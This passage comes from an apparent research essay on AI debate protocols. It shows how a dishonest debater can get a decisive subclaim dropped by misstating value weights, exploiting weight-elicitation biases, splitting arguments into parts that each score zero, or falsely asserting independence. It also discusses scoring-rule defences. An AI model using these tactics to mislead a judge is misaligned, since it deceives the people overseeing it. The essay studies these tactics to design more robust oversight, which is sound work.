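Besides causing delay, a debater who can't get the decisive crux dropped may be able to hide it among cruxes that hardly matter. If the judge has time for only five debates, and a crux with an honest probability of 0.2 has the same score of 9 as a hundred of these, the scores no longer help the judge choose which to debate.

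Neither debater can keep a subclaim in the debate if its stakes are small enough. The value of information is highest at the break-even probability, where it equals b·h / (b + h), with b the benefit and h the harm. If the benefit is 10 and the debate costs 2, this maximum falls below the cost once the harm is less than 2.5, and then no stated probability, true or false, can get the subclaim into the debate. This limit is only as reliable as the value weights b and h.

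## Misstated value weights

A debater who can't get away with a false probability can misstate the stakes instead. Suppose the debater arguing for approval reports the honest prior of 0.2 but puts the harm at 8 instead of 90. Settling C then appears to be worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is less than the debate's cost of 2, so the rule drops C. Approval appears to have an expected value of 8 − 1.6 = 6.4, so the judge approves a policy whose expected value is really −10, the same loss that a false prior of 0.02 caused.

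The two lies are interchangeable because, when the judge would approve without a debate, the value of information is the product p·h. Its honest value is 18, and the debater has to reduce it by a factor of more than nine to get it below 2.

The debater for rejection has to understate the benefit, because exaggerating the harm gains nothing. At a prior of 0.2 the judge already rejects, so the value of information is (1 − p)·b, which doesn't depend on h. Any stated benefit below 2.5 gets C dropped, and the judge then blocks a policy that would probably have been harmless.

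A debater can also shrink both weights together. If the debater for rejection states the benefit as 1 and the harm as 9, the ratio is still correct and so is the break-even probability. A judge who checks only whether the harm is nine times the benefit will find nothing wrong. But settling C now appears to be worth 0.8, which is less than the debate's cost of 2. This lie makes the whole decision look unimportant, which helps whichever side the judge already leans towards. To prevent it, the same person should set b, h and k, in the same unit.

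### Dividing the lie

Since only the product counts, the debater for approval can spread the lie over both numbers.

| Misstated | Stated probability | Stated harm | Value of information | Result under the rule (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 90 | 8 | debate |
| probability | 0.02 | 90 | 1.8 | drop |
| harm | 0.20 | 8 | 1.6 | drop |
| both | 0.06 | 30 | 1.8 | drop |

Each number in the last row is off by a factor of about three, which may pass for ordinary disagreement where a factor of ten would not. The harm is itself the number of people who fall ill multiplied by how bad each case is, so the debater can understate three numbers and needs to state each at slightly less than half its honest value. A judge who checks the numbers one at a time and accepts an error of a factor of 2.5 in each has accepted an error of more than a factor of 15 in the product.

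Dividing the lie between the probability and the harm does make it easier to defeat, because the opponent needs to correct only one of them for C to be examined. Correcting the probability to 0.2 raises the value of information to 6, and correcting the harm to 90 raises it to 5.4. The opponent should therefore attack whichever number is easier to disprove, usually a factual one such as the number of people affected.

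### Whose weights they are

A judge can't check a debater's value weights against outcomes the way they can check probabilities. Of all the harms to which a debater gives a probability of 0.02, about one in fifty should turn out to be real, and a judge can count them over enough debates.

Most of the evidence on weights comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, in which people weight several objectives, such as cost and health, score each option on each objective, and compare the weighted totals. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, point out that when two ways of asking produce different weights, nobody can tell which set better reflects the person's opinion. So to call a weight of 8 false, someone must first know whose opinion it is supposed to reflect.

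The judge is the obvious candidate to set the weights, because knowing more about liver damage gives a debater no authority over how much it matters. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) describes the usual division of labour, in which experts estimate how the options will perform and decision makers supply the weights. If a debate protocol enforces this, the debater can't directly enter a weight of 8.

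Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list the distortion of weights to favour a desired option among the known biases, but the evidence they cite is anecdotal. The argument for keeping debaters away from the weights therefore rests on the debaters' incentives, not on a record like the one for construction costs. To counter wishful probabilities, they suggest scoring rules and hypothetical bets, but for weights they suggest consulting people with different values and cross-checking the answers. A bet on a weight could not be settled, because no event determines how bad an illness is.

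The judge may not be the person who would fall ill, which is a reason to ask the affected public for the weights instead. Stakeholders are often asked, and supplied the weights in 33 of the 61 environmental and energy decisions that Marttunen and colleagues examined. Experts supplied them in 17, and policy makers or decision makers in three. But the weights depend on who is invited. Environmental objectives received an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22, and Marttunen and colleagues note that few participants would have had to bear the costs. A debater who can suggest whom to consult therefore has considerable influence over the weights.

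### How the question shapes the answer

The more serious objection is that people's stated weights depend on how the question is worded, so a debater who can't supply a weight may still be able to influence it by choosing the wording.

In multi-criteria analysis, the weight of an objective should depend on how far apart the options' outcomes are on that objective. If a new option widens the range of costs from €100,000 to €500,000, cost should get more weight. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjust their weights less than this requires. Their index of adjustment is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) reviews the experiments and gives their average result as 0.34.

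The method of asking people for their weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods, and Monat lists the scores. The lowest score, 0.12, came from asking people directly how important each objective is. Swing weighting, which asks how much it matters to go from the worst outcome to the best on each objective, scored 0.62. Asking people how much of one objective they would give up for more of another scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

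Monat uses an invented choice between three cars to show what can go wrong. The cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Each objective is scored from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best. The cheapest car therefore gets a total of 7 and the most expensive gets 3, although the most expensive costs only $200 more and is better on everything else. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car would win easily. With the partial adjustment typical of swing weighting, the cheapest still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

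A debater could exploit this without stating a false number. Suppose a harmful policy would make 100 people ill, and the judge thinks this is nine times as bad as the benefit is good. The debater asks the judge to weight avoiding illness on a scale from no cases to 1,000. The correct weight for the whole scale is ninety times the benefit, but a judge who ignores the range still says nine. Since 100 cases are a tenth of the scale, the harm enters the calculation as 9 instead of 90. Settling C then appears to be worth only 1.8, so the rule drops it.

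A judge who made a third of the required adjustment would put the harm at 36. At the honest prior, C would then be worth 7.2 and go to debate. But the debater could get it dropped by stating a probability just under 0.056 instead of 0.022, which means understating the honest prior by a factor of less than four.

Debaters can also manipulate the scoring scale after the judge has chosen the weights. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that, even with fixed weights, the ranking of the options depends on the scale used to score them. Monat proposes that the decision maker set the ends of every scale from experience, without regard to the options on offer. In a debate, the judge could do this once and use the same scales for every policy, so that the debaters could not alter them.

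**Splitting.** Presenting an objective in more detail tends to increase its weight. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) was among the first studies of this effect, and Marttunen and colleagues report that every experiment on the effect has found it. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) studied it in local residents and students weighing a real plan to regulate a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, these participants showed the bias even though the researchers had told them to avoid it.

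*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports one set of averages that shows the size of this effect. An objective's weight rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when participants saw it split into four parts and the competing objective split into two, which doubled its weight relative to the other. A debater arguing for approval could list cheaper food, longer shelf life, less waste and new jobs separately, and put the harm in one line. If that halved the weight of the harm relative to the benefit, and the benefit still counted as 10, the harm would count as 45. The debater could then get C dropped by stating a prior just under 0.044, which cuts the prior by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 9.

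The effect is much less regular in individuals. One participant's weight in the same experiment hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.79, and *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting an objective can lower its weight as well as raise it. A debater therefore can't rely on the trick with any one judge, but training over thousands of debates rewards whatever works on average.

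To reduce the splitting bias, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend that people first divide the weight among a few main headings and then divide each heading's share among the items below it. But this produces a different distortion. In 71 percent of the 103 sets of weights that Marttunen and colleagues tested, the average item under the heading with the fewest items got more weight than the average item under the heading with the most. A debater who wanted liver damage to count for less would therefore leave the benefits undivided and list liver damage among ten other health effects. The true weights are unknown, so some of these differences may reflect what people really thought. Even so, the judge should choose the procedure and the headings before the debaters write their lists.

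Another option is to correct the weights afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models people as starting from equal weights and adjusting too little, then uses the model to infer the weights they meant. The method was tried on employees of an electric utility. However, Marttunen and colleagues found no general tendency towards equal weights in their real cases, where the highest weight on a main objective averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15. It is therefore doubtful that one correction would suit every judge.

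**Starting numbers.** Two standard methods for eliciting weights differ mainly in their starting point. SMART gives the least important objective 10 points and works upwards, while swing weighting gives the most important objective 100 and works downwards. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, had university students use both to choose a means of transport. SMART produced smaller weights than swing weighting for the least important objectives and larger weights for the most important.

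In Pöyhönen's example, the same person might give four objectives 10, 20, 40 and 70 points by the first method and 70, 80, 90 and 100 by the second. The most important objective then has seven times the weight of the least important by the first method and about 1.4 times by the second. If the most important objective were avoiding the harm in the base example and the least important were gaining the benefit, the harm would count as 70 or about 14. At a prior of 0.1, settling C would be worth 7 or about 1.4, so the choice of method would decide whether anyone debated it.

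Having the judge state value weights in words doesn't avoid the problem. In one popular method, "strongly more important" counts as a ratio of 5, but in a revised version of its scale it counts as 2.33. Pöyhönen found that people used the phrase about equally often with both scales, in 22 percent of answers with the first and 18 percent with the second. The debater who proposes the scale can therefore halve a weight without changing the judge's answers.

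Rezaei and colleagues favour a method that compares every objective with both the best and the worst. It gave more weight to the important objectives and less to the unimportant ones, which they consider less biased. But they had no true weights to compare the results with, so they can't show that the method came closer to what the students cared about. Pöyhönen puts more hope in letting people see the consequences of their answers and revise them. Pöyhönen also had some preliminary evidence, from small groups, that learning how the method works reduces the biases.

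The debater is still no better a source of weights than the judge, because an inconsistent judge errs in both directions, while a debater who wants C dropped always errs in the same one. But since the judge is inconsistent, a single number from the judge is a weak basis for leaving a crux unexamined.

### Keeping a crux for any acceptable weight

A judge who can't defend one exact weight may still be able to rule out most weights. Pöyhönen describes preference programming, in which people give intervals instead of single numbers. The dropping rule could use such an interval by keeping C if any weight in it makes C worth debating.

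Suppose the judge accepts any harm weight from 30 to 120 and the stated prior is 0.06. At the lowest weight, settling C is worth 0.06 × 30 = 1.8, so the rule would drop it. At the highest, it is worth 0.06 × 120 = 7.2, well over the cost of the debate, so C stays. The divided lie from the table now fails because the debater no longer chooses which acceptable weight counts.

For this test, the judge only has to check the highest acceptable values of the benefit and the harm, because raising either one never lowers the value of information for a given prior. With probabilities, the judge had to check the whole interval.

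Preference programming normally ends when one option is better throughout the intervals. Stopping then would be wrong here, because with a prior of 0.06, approval is the better choice for every harm from 30 to 120, yet settling C can be worth 7.2. The range test has the same flaw with probabilities.

Debating C also makes the disagreement about weights matter less. A judge who learns for certain whether the policy is harmful should reject it if it is and approve it if it isn't, at any weight above zero. With a prior of 0.06, even a judge who is correct only nine times in ten would make the same decision after the debate for every harm between 30 and 120. This is a reason to spend the 2 units when people can't agree on weights but can investigate the facts.

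This defence doesn't protect against a false prior. At a harm of 120, the debater can still get C dropped by stating a probability below about 0.017. To prevent this, the judge would have to combine the set of weights with the earlier test over both debaters' probabilities.

The result now depends on who sets the upper bound. The debater for approval will argue for a low bound, and the debater for rejection will want a high one, because at a harm of more than 200 even a crux with an honestly estimated probability of 0.01 is debated. A hundred such debates would not be worth holding if the harm is really 90. The bound should therefore come from the judge, or from a survey of the people affected, before either debater has spoken. A published standard would also do, but its range may be too narrow to add much protection. For example, the upper end of the British range for a year of healthy life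 is only one and a half times the lower end.

Raw survey answers shouldn't set the bound either. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment. The stakeholder may have meant this or may have ignored the ranges. Showing people the exchange rate their answers imply, and asking whether they accept it, would distinguish the two cases.

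Some people refuse on principle to trade health or nature for money at any exchange rate, so their highest acceptable weight is unlimited. Including that weight would send C to debate at any prior between zero and 0.8, however remote the harm. Excluding it means overruling a sincerely held value on grounds of cost, which is a political decision that can't be derived from a value-of-information formula.

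### Choices with no single right answer

Even with a set of acceptable weights, someone must choose a single number when the calculation needs one, such as in the final comparison of options. A debater who may pick any harm from 30 to 120 can pick whichever value helps each time and defend each choice.

Pfau and Irving (2025) study the general form of this problem in *Unexploitable search*. When a task has many good solutions, an AI system with a hidden aim can always choose the ones that serve that aim. In their example, an assistant gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked.

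A proposed zero-sum game is meant to make such choices unpredictable. Bob picks a test that labels some answers "evil", and Alice gives an answer without seeing the test. If her answer passes, she wins. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that passes and scores about as well on the task. If Alice kept giving one type of answer, Bob would learn to pick tests that catch it. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random among all high-scoring answers.

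Pfau and Irving guarantee only that at least half of Alice's answers are good, which they call a weak goal. The guarantee assumes that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score. It applies only to low-stakes settings, where no single failure is a catastrophe. They report no experiments, and it is unclear whether the argument holds under realistic limits on computing power.

One commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved Alice worse. Bob could label good answers "evil", and Alice would have to give bad ones part of the time to stay unpredictable. The respondent answered that most high-scoring answers are harmless, so an Alice who is always good is already close to random, but conceded that ruling out harmful answers altogether would take a very strong assumption about the tests available to Bob. That assumption probably fails for hidden flaws in code.

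The same idea applied to weights would make the debater's choice within the acceptable set random, or at least unrelated to which side it helps. If the harm were drawn evenly from 30 to 120, then at a stated prior of 0.06 the rule would drop C only when the draw fell below 33.3, about 4 percent of the time. A debater free to choose the harm could get C dropped every time by choosing a value below 33.3. An opponent could also play Bob's part across many debates by showing that a debater gives the same illness low weights whenever arguing for approval.

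Pfau and Irving's game also fits poorly in other ways. It needs a reward that measures how good each answer is, and the only such measure for weights is what the judge finds acceptable, so the game can't help set the bounds. A random draw also protects only the average over many debates, while a single dropped crux may concern a very harmful policy. Checking the highest acceptable weight would have kept C every time.

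Instead of using a random draw for the final comparison, the judge can more simply fix one weight per illness in advance and use it in every debate. The debaters then can't influence the weights, but any error in a weight recurs in every debate. By contrast, an AI system that writes software has to keep some freedom, because a programmer can't list the one correct way to write a program.

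## Decisive subclaims that score low although every stated probability is true

Even if the judge sets the value weights and every probability is reported honestly, a debater still decides how to divide the argument, and can split a question worth debating into parts that don't seem worth debating.

Suppose the policy in the base example is a permit for a chemical plant. The harm is a leak, which happens only if a valve, an alarm and a pump all fail. Each fails with probability 0.3, independently of the others, so the probability of a leak is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Approval has an expected value of 9.73 − 2.43 = 7.3, so the judge would approve without a debate. Settling whether there will be a leak is worth 0.027 × 90 = 2.43, which is more than the debate's cost of 2, so the rule keeps the question.

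Now the debater for approval lists the three safeguards as separate subclaims, and the judge scores them one at a time. If the valve works, there can be no leak and the judge approves. If the valve fails, the probability of a leak rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is still below the break-even probability of 0.1. Approval then has an expected value of 9.1 − 8.1 = 1, so the judge still approves. Learning about the valve never changes the decision, so it is worth nothing. The same is true of the alarm and the pump.

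Learning about two safeguards together changes the decision only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.09. The leak then depends on the third safeguard alone, and approval has an expected value of 7 − 27 = −20. The judge avoids that loss by rejecting, so learning about the pair has a value of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8.

| What the judge learns about | When the decision changes | Gain in that case | Value of information | Result under the rule (k = 2) |
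|---|---|---|---|---|
| one safeguard | never | none | 0 | drop |
| two safeguards | both fail (probability 0.09) | 20 | 1.8 | drop |
| all three | all fail (probability 0.027) | 90 | 2.43 | debate |

The table deducts 2 for each debate, however many safeguards the debate covers. This is reasonable for the undivided question, because a debater who denies that there will be a leak only has to name one safeguard that will work, and the debate can focus on that one.

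The split loses little in this case, because the debate's net value was only 0.43. A finer split can hide a more valuable debate. With ten independent safeguards that each fail with probability 0.77, the probability of a leak is 0.073 and settling the whole question is worth 6.6. Examining any one safeguard is still worth nothing, because finding that it fails only raises the probability of a leak to 0.095. Examining any two together is worth 1.4.

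The debater for rejection can do the same by listing ways for the leak to happen. Suppose the honest probability of a leak is 0.2, so the judge would reject, and settling the question is worth 8. The debater divides the question into four independent causes, each with a probability of about 0.054. The judge would still reject after confirming one cause, or after ruling out one or two, which lowers the probability of a leak to 0.154 or 0.106. Each cause and each pair of causes therefore scores exactly 0. The judge blocks the policy, for a result of 0, when a debate about the whole question would have had a net value of 6.

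Neither debater has said anything false, but a truthful split only helps the side that is already ahead. The combined probability stays correct, so the judge still picks the option it supports. A debater who wants the judge to pick the other option has to add a falsehood.

### Information that pays only in combination

Decision analysts call information about cases like the three safeguards superadditive. *Additivity of Information Value in Two-Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) defines information about two uncertainties as superadditive if resolving both is worth more than the sum of the values of resolving each alone, and derives conditions under which this happens even when the two are independent.

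*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) applies the economic terms "substitutes" and "complements" to information. Two pieces of information are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable. To someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because either one alone is little help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. The plant's safeguards are complements in the same way.

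Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that a group of observations is worth at least as much as any part of it, but that value of information need not show diminishing returns. They explain that a decision maker may need several observations before acting differently. The valve's failure brings the judge close to rejecting, but it takes a second failure to make the judge reject.

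*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that one source can reduce the value of another only if some result from the first would change the decision. If no result would, the first source is worth nothing alone but may still raise the value of the second. Learning about the valve puts the probability of a leak at 0 or 0.09, and approval is the better choice at both. Yet it raises the value of learning about the alarm from 0 to an average of 1.8, because learning about the alarm is worth 6 in the 30 percent of cases where the valve fails.

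The worked example of Shah and colleagues has three possible states and three options. In it, consulting a source that is worthless on its own raises the value of another source by a quarter, because the first makes one state less likely and the second is good at telling the remaining two apart. The theorem covers choices among a finite number of options, which fits a debate that ends in approval or rejection. It also implies that a subclaim that scores zero can only leave the value of the others unchanged or raise it, so a zero score is a poor reason to drop a subclaim.

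The documentation for BCEA, a software package for health economics, warns users about this problem. It explains how to rank a model's inputs by the value of learning each one alone, then adds that a low-ranked input may still be valuable in conjunction with others, especially in decision trees, where the model multiplies probabilities. When a probability is a product of several uncertain factors, as the probability of a leak is, learning one factor helps the analyst little while the others remain uncertain.

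### Debating one subclaim at a time

A judge can debate the valve first and stop if it works, because that settles the question. If it fails, the judge can go on to the alarm and then, if necessary, to the pump. On average this takes 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 debates. If we deduct 1 for each debate, the expected gain of 2.43 exceeds the expected deduction of 1.39, so starting with the valve is worthwhile. A judge following the dropping rule would never start, because the rule gives the valve a value of 0.

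*The Value of Sequential Information* (Miller, 1975) describes the general problem of buying information in stages. The first piece also helps the buyer decide whether to buy more, so it is worth more than it would be alone. Miller concludes that the buyer has to know the prices of all the pieces before deciding whether to buy any. At a price of 2 per debate, going through the safeguards in order would cost 2.78 on average, which is more than it is worth, but it would be worth doing at any price below about 1.75. A correct score for the valve therefore depends on the cost of debating the alarm and the pump.

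Griffin and Claxton (2007) make the same point about medical research in *Interpreting the Expected Value of Perfect Information about Parameters*. Analysts rule out further study of an input if its value is zero, but an input with no value in a one-off study may have a high value when it is studied first in a series of studies. They note that most published analyses had considered only one-off designs.

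Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call an analysis myopic if it assumes that the decision maker will make only one more observation. Designers of expert systems settled for myopic analysis because an exact analysis would have to consider every possible sequence of observations, which is intractable. The paper offers a nonmyopic approximation that relies on the statistical behaviour of large samples, so it would be less useful for a debate about three safeguards.

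Past experience may not correct the error either. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) models a community whose members each choose one source of information and pass on what they learn. In this model, the community can get stuck permanently on inferior sources, because what people already know makes those sources the best next choice. Similarly, a judge who reviewed individual debates about valves would see that none had changed a decision.

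### A shared cause of failure

The debater for approval can do much more damage by lying about how the safeguards relate to each other. Suppose the valve, the alarm and the pump all run on one power supply and fail only when it does. Each still fails with probability 0.3, so the three probabilities the debater reports are true. But the safeguards fail together, so the probability of a leak is 0.3 instead of the 0.027 it would be if they failed independently.

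Approval then has an expected value of 7 − 27 = −20, so the judge should reject. Settling the question is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Settling whether the valve will fail is also worth 7, because it answers the question for all three safeguards. The debater only has to say that the failures are independent for the judge to give each safeguard a score of 0, drop all three, and approve a policy that appears to be worth 7.3.

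| | What the debater claims | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each safeguard fails | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a leak | 0.027 | 0.3 |
| Expected value of approving | 7.3 | −20 |
| Better option | approve | reject |
| Value of learning about the valve | 0 | 7 |
| Value of settling the whole question | 2.43 | 7 |

The false statement is easy to overlook because it may not be on the list of subclaims. If the agreed rule multiplies the probabilities, the false statement is part of the aggregator. An opponent who checks the valve, the alarm and the pump separately will find each number correct. If the test over both debaters' numbers covers only these, it doesn't help either, because both debaters say 0.3.

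Rejection can be the better choice even when the safeguards share only some causes of failure. Suppose a power cut with a probability of 0.09 disables all three, and their other failures are independent and bring each safeguard's total probability of failure to 0.3. The probability of a leak is then 0.101, which is high enough to make rejection the better choice, although power cuts account for less than a third of each safeguard's failures.

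The attack works only if the judge is very sure that the safeguards are independent. If the judge thinks there is a 15 percent chance that they share a single cause, the probability of a leak is 0.068, a failed valve raises it to 0.23, and debating the valve is worth 3.8. The rule drops the valve only if the judge puts the chance of a shared cause below about 8 percent. Independence should therefore be listed as a subclaim with its own probability, so that a debater who wants the judge to be almost certain of it has to say so openly. That probability may also be false, but an opponent can contest it like any other misstated number.

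### Scoring groups as well as single subclaims

An obvious response to splitting is to score groups of subclaims, but the number of groups grows quickly. Three subclaims form 7 groups, counting single subclaims and the full set. Ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. The 99 papers in Li and colleagues' example would form about 6 × 10^29. Scoring only pairs would reduce that to 4,851, but the safeguards still wouldn't be examined, because each pair of them is worth 1.8.

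Calculating each score is also difficult in theory. Krause and Guestrin prove that computing the exact value of a group is intractable even in a very simple type of model, where all the observations depend on one hidden cause and are otherwise independent. Random sampling can still estimate the value to within a small fixed error, which is usually accurate enough to compare a score with a cost of 2, so the number of groups is the bigger obstacle.

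When subclaims are substitutes, so that the value of information shows diminishing returns, a judge who keeps adding the subclaim that helps most will get at least 63 percent of the best possible value. For complements, Chen and Waggoner prove that no method can guarantee any fraction of the best value unless it checks exponentially many groups of subclaims. They also found that it is impossible, in general, to redesign a decision problem so that given pieces of information become substitutes.

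These are worst cases, and the simple method often does better than this on real data. When Krause and Guestrin chose times of day for reading temperature sensors, the simple method picked almost the same times as the optimal method once the number of readings was large. When they chose which six positions in a DNA sequence to ask an expert about, the optimal method made 25 percent fewer errors than the simple one. Both tests measured uncertainty instead of the value of a decision. More importantly, nobody had arranged the data to defeat the simple method, as a dishonest debater would.

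The judge can avoid most of the search by scoring the whole question first. A group is worth at least as much as any of its parts, so no subclaim or smaller group within the question can score higher than the whole. If the whole scores below k, the judge can drop all of it after one calculation. Low scores for the parts are no reason to drop a question that scores above k as a whole. The judge therefore keeps the original question about the leak, which scores 2.43, and the question with four possible causes, which scores 8.

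The judge still has to decide which subclaim to debate, and the individual scores don't help here. Planning several steps ahead would work better, as with the valve, but it becomes hard to compute as the list grows. The judge could also choose at random, which doesn't require scores.

Scoring the whole question also fails if the debater lies about dependence. Suppose the debater adds a fourth safeguard that runs on the same power supply and claims all four are independent. The claimed probability of a leak falls to 0.0081, and the whole question scores 0.73. Every smaller group scores less, so the judge drops everything. The true probability of a leak is still 0.3, and the question is still worth 7.

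### Letting the opponent regroup

The judge can ask the opponent to name the groups that matter instead of searching through all of them. An opponent who knows that the three safeguards either all work or all fail proposes them as one subclaim, and the judge makes one calculation. If the opponent also suspects that the safeguards share a power supply, it can say so, and the judge can use the corrected probability.

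Scoring subclaims as a group gives the opponent a new way to waste the judge's time. Adding members never lowers a group's score, so an opponent can attach any number of irrelevant subclaims to one that passes the test. The judge can catch this by removing each member in turn and checking whether the score falls. Removing the pump lowers the score from 2.43 to 1.8, so the pump belongs in the group. A member whose removal changes nothing is padding. The judge shouldn't require each member to add at least k, though, because the pump adds only 0.63, and the rule would exclude it and break up the group again.

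An opponent may also object to how the subclaims fit together rather than to any one of them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make a series of true claims with a misleading implication, and the honest debater had to dispute one of the claims even though all of them were true. They added a question to every round, asking which side's answer to the main question was better given the answers so far. The honest debater could then choose that question and explain why the implication was misleading.

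In the plant example, this question would let the opponent argue that three probabilities of 0.3 don't imply a joint probability of 0.027. But it would have to be exempt from the dropping rule. Otherwise the debater for approval could claim that the implication is almost certainly sound, and the judge would drop the only question that lets the opponent raise the shared power supply.

Regrouping and the extra question both work only if the opponent notices the connection. Two copies of one model may both overlook the power supply, just as they may share a wrong estimate of a single probability. An opponent who benefits from the mistake also has no reason to mention it.

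### Conditioning on earlier answers

Barnes and Christiano accounted for dependence between claims by changing how debaters state their probabilities. In their example, a dishonest debater argues that if claims A and B are both true, the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater is confident that at least one of them is false but doesn't know which. If the honest debater gives each claim a probability of 50 percent, this misrepresents their view, because a judge who treated the claims as independent would calculate a 25 percent chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, the honest debater says that A is 50 percent likely, and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

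For the plant, each debater would state the probability that the valve fails, the probability that the alarm fails if the valve has failed, and the probability that the pump fails if both have. With one shared power supply, the honest answers are 0.3, 1 and 1, so the probability that all three fail is 0.3. From these numbers, the judge finds that approval is the wrong choice and that learning about the valve is worth 7.

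The debater for approval now has to state that the alarm fails with probability 0.3 after the valve has failed, which is false, although the separate probability of 0.3 was true. If the opponent says this probability is 1, the judge can apply the test to the product, using both debaters' numbers. The probability of a leak then ranges from 0.027 to 0.3. This range includes the break-even probability, so the question stays in the debate.

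Checking such statements against a record takes longer than checking ordinary probabilities. If the debater is right about independence, the valve and the alarm both fail in only 9 percent of cases, so the judge would need about eleven plants to test the last number once. Their rule also covers only the questions that one debater has written. Answers depend on that debater's earlier answers, so a connection with a subclaim that the other debater introduced can still go unstated.

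Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this gap by having one debater state a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims in a round. Three safeguards have eight combinations. Their bound on the work this takes contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by more than eight, and ten subclaims bring the factor to about a billion. The protocol therefore needs the number of subclaims in a round to stay small, and it could not handle a debater who splits an argument into 99 parts at once.

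If nobody can defend the conditional probabilities, the judge can still set an upper limit on the probability of a leak. However their failures are related, the three safeguards can't all fail more often than the most reliable one does. If the pump fails with probability 0.02, a leak is at most that likely, so settling the question is worth at most 1.8 and the judge can safely drop it. If each safeguard fails with probability 0.3, the probability of a leak could be anything from 0 to 0.3, so the judge has to keep the question. The drawback is that this limit ignores the extra protection from independent backups. Two pumps that fail independently, each with probability 0.1, make a leak so unlikely that settling the question is worth only 0.9, but a judge using the limit would still send it to debate.

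Conditioning doesn't reveal where a flaw is, and Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could exploit this. In their formal logic version, a debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false, and if A is false, the first assertion is false. Splitting each assertion the same way gives four, of which exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Six rounds of splitting give 64 assertions.

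Suppose F is "there will be no leak", and both debaters know that F is false. The honest debater can say only that each of the 64 assertions has a 1 in 64 chance of being the false one. If the judge scores them one at a time and otherwise accepts the argument, each is worth at most 90/64, or about 1.4, so the rule drops all of them. With conditioning, the honest debater can add that if the first 63 are true, the last must be false, so the whole argument has zero probability. But the judge can't confirm this by examining one assertion, because that assertion will almost certainly be true. The dishonest debater will insist that all 64 are true, and a sound argument with 64 steps would look much the same to the judge.

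Barnes and Christiano built arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. In an honest argument they laid out for comparison, the two sides' probabilities for the final steps differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100 percent against 96). The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which they considered probably unreasonable to ask. Their debates had no rule for dropping low-scoring subclaims, and the debaters weren't trying to lower anyone's scores, but the splits that made the flaw hard to find would have produced low scores anyway.

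## Scoring and randomly auditing the debaters' numbers

An opponent will contest a false probability only if it notices the error and benefits from objecting. A reward for accuracy would discourage false numbers even when nobody objects.

Barnes and Christiano's revised rules score debaters' probabilities with a proper scoring rule, because rewarding only wins encourages debaters to exaggerate. Suppose an honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge prefers the debater whose number was closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98 percent of the time. Under a proper scoring rule, a debater maximises its expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Debaters are then trained to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

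The scoring rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual result. If the claim is true, the exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If it is false, the exaggerator loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. The exaggerator therefore scores lower on average (0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3, or about −0.09) despite winning 98 percent of the time.

Squared error is a simpler proper rule, and most of the arithmetic below uses it. If a debater states a probability r for C, the penalty is (1 − r)² if C is true and r² if C is false. When the true probability is q, the expected penalty comes to

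q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term reflects real uncertainty about C, so nobody can avoid it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals q. A debater who reports 0.02 when the truth is 0.2 has an expected penalty of 0.1924 instead of 0.16, so the lie adds 0.0324.

### A false number that prevents its own scoring

The judge can apply this penalty only after settling C. In the base example, a debater who says 0.02 gets C dropped and faces no penalty, while one who says 0.2 has to debate C and faces an expected penalty of 0.16. Scoring only the debated subclaims therefore gives debaters another reason to lie. Rewarding accuracy instead of penalizing errors would create the opposite bias, because debaters would want to keep any subclaim whose answer they could predict, however little it mattered.

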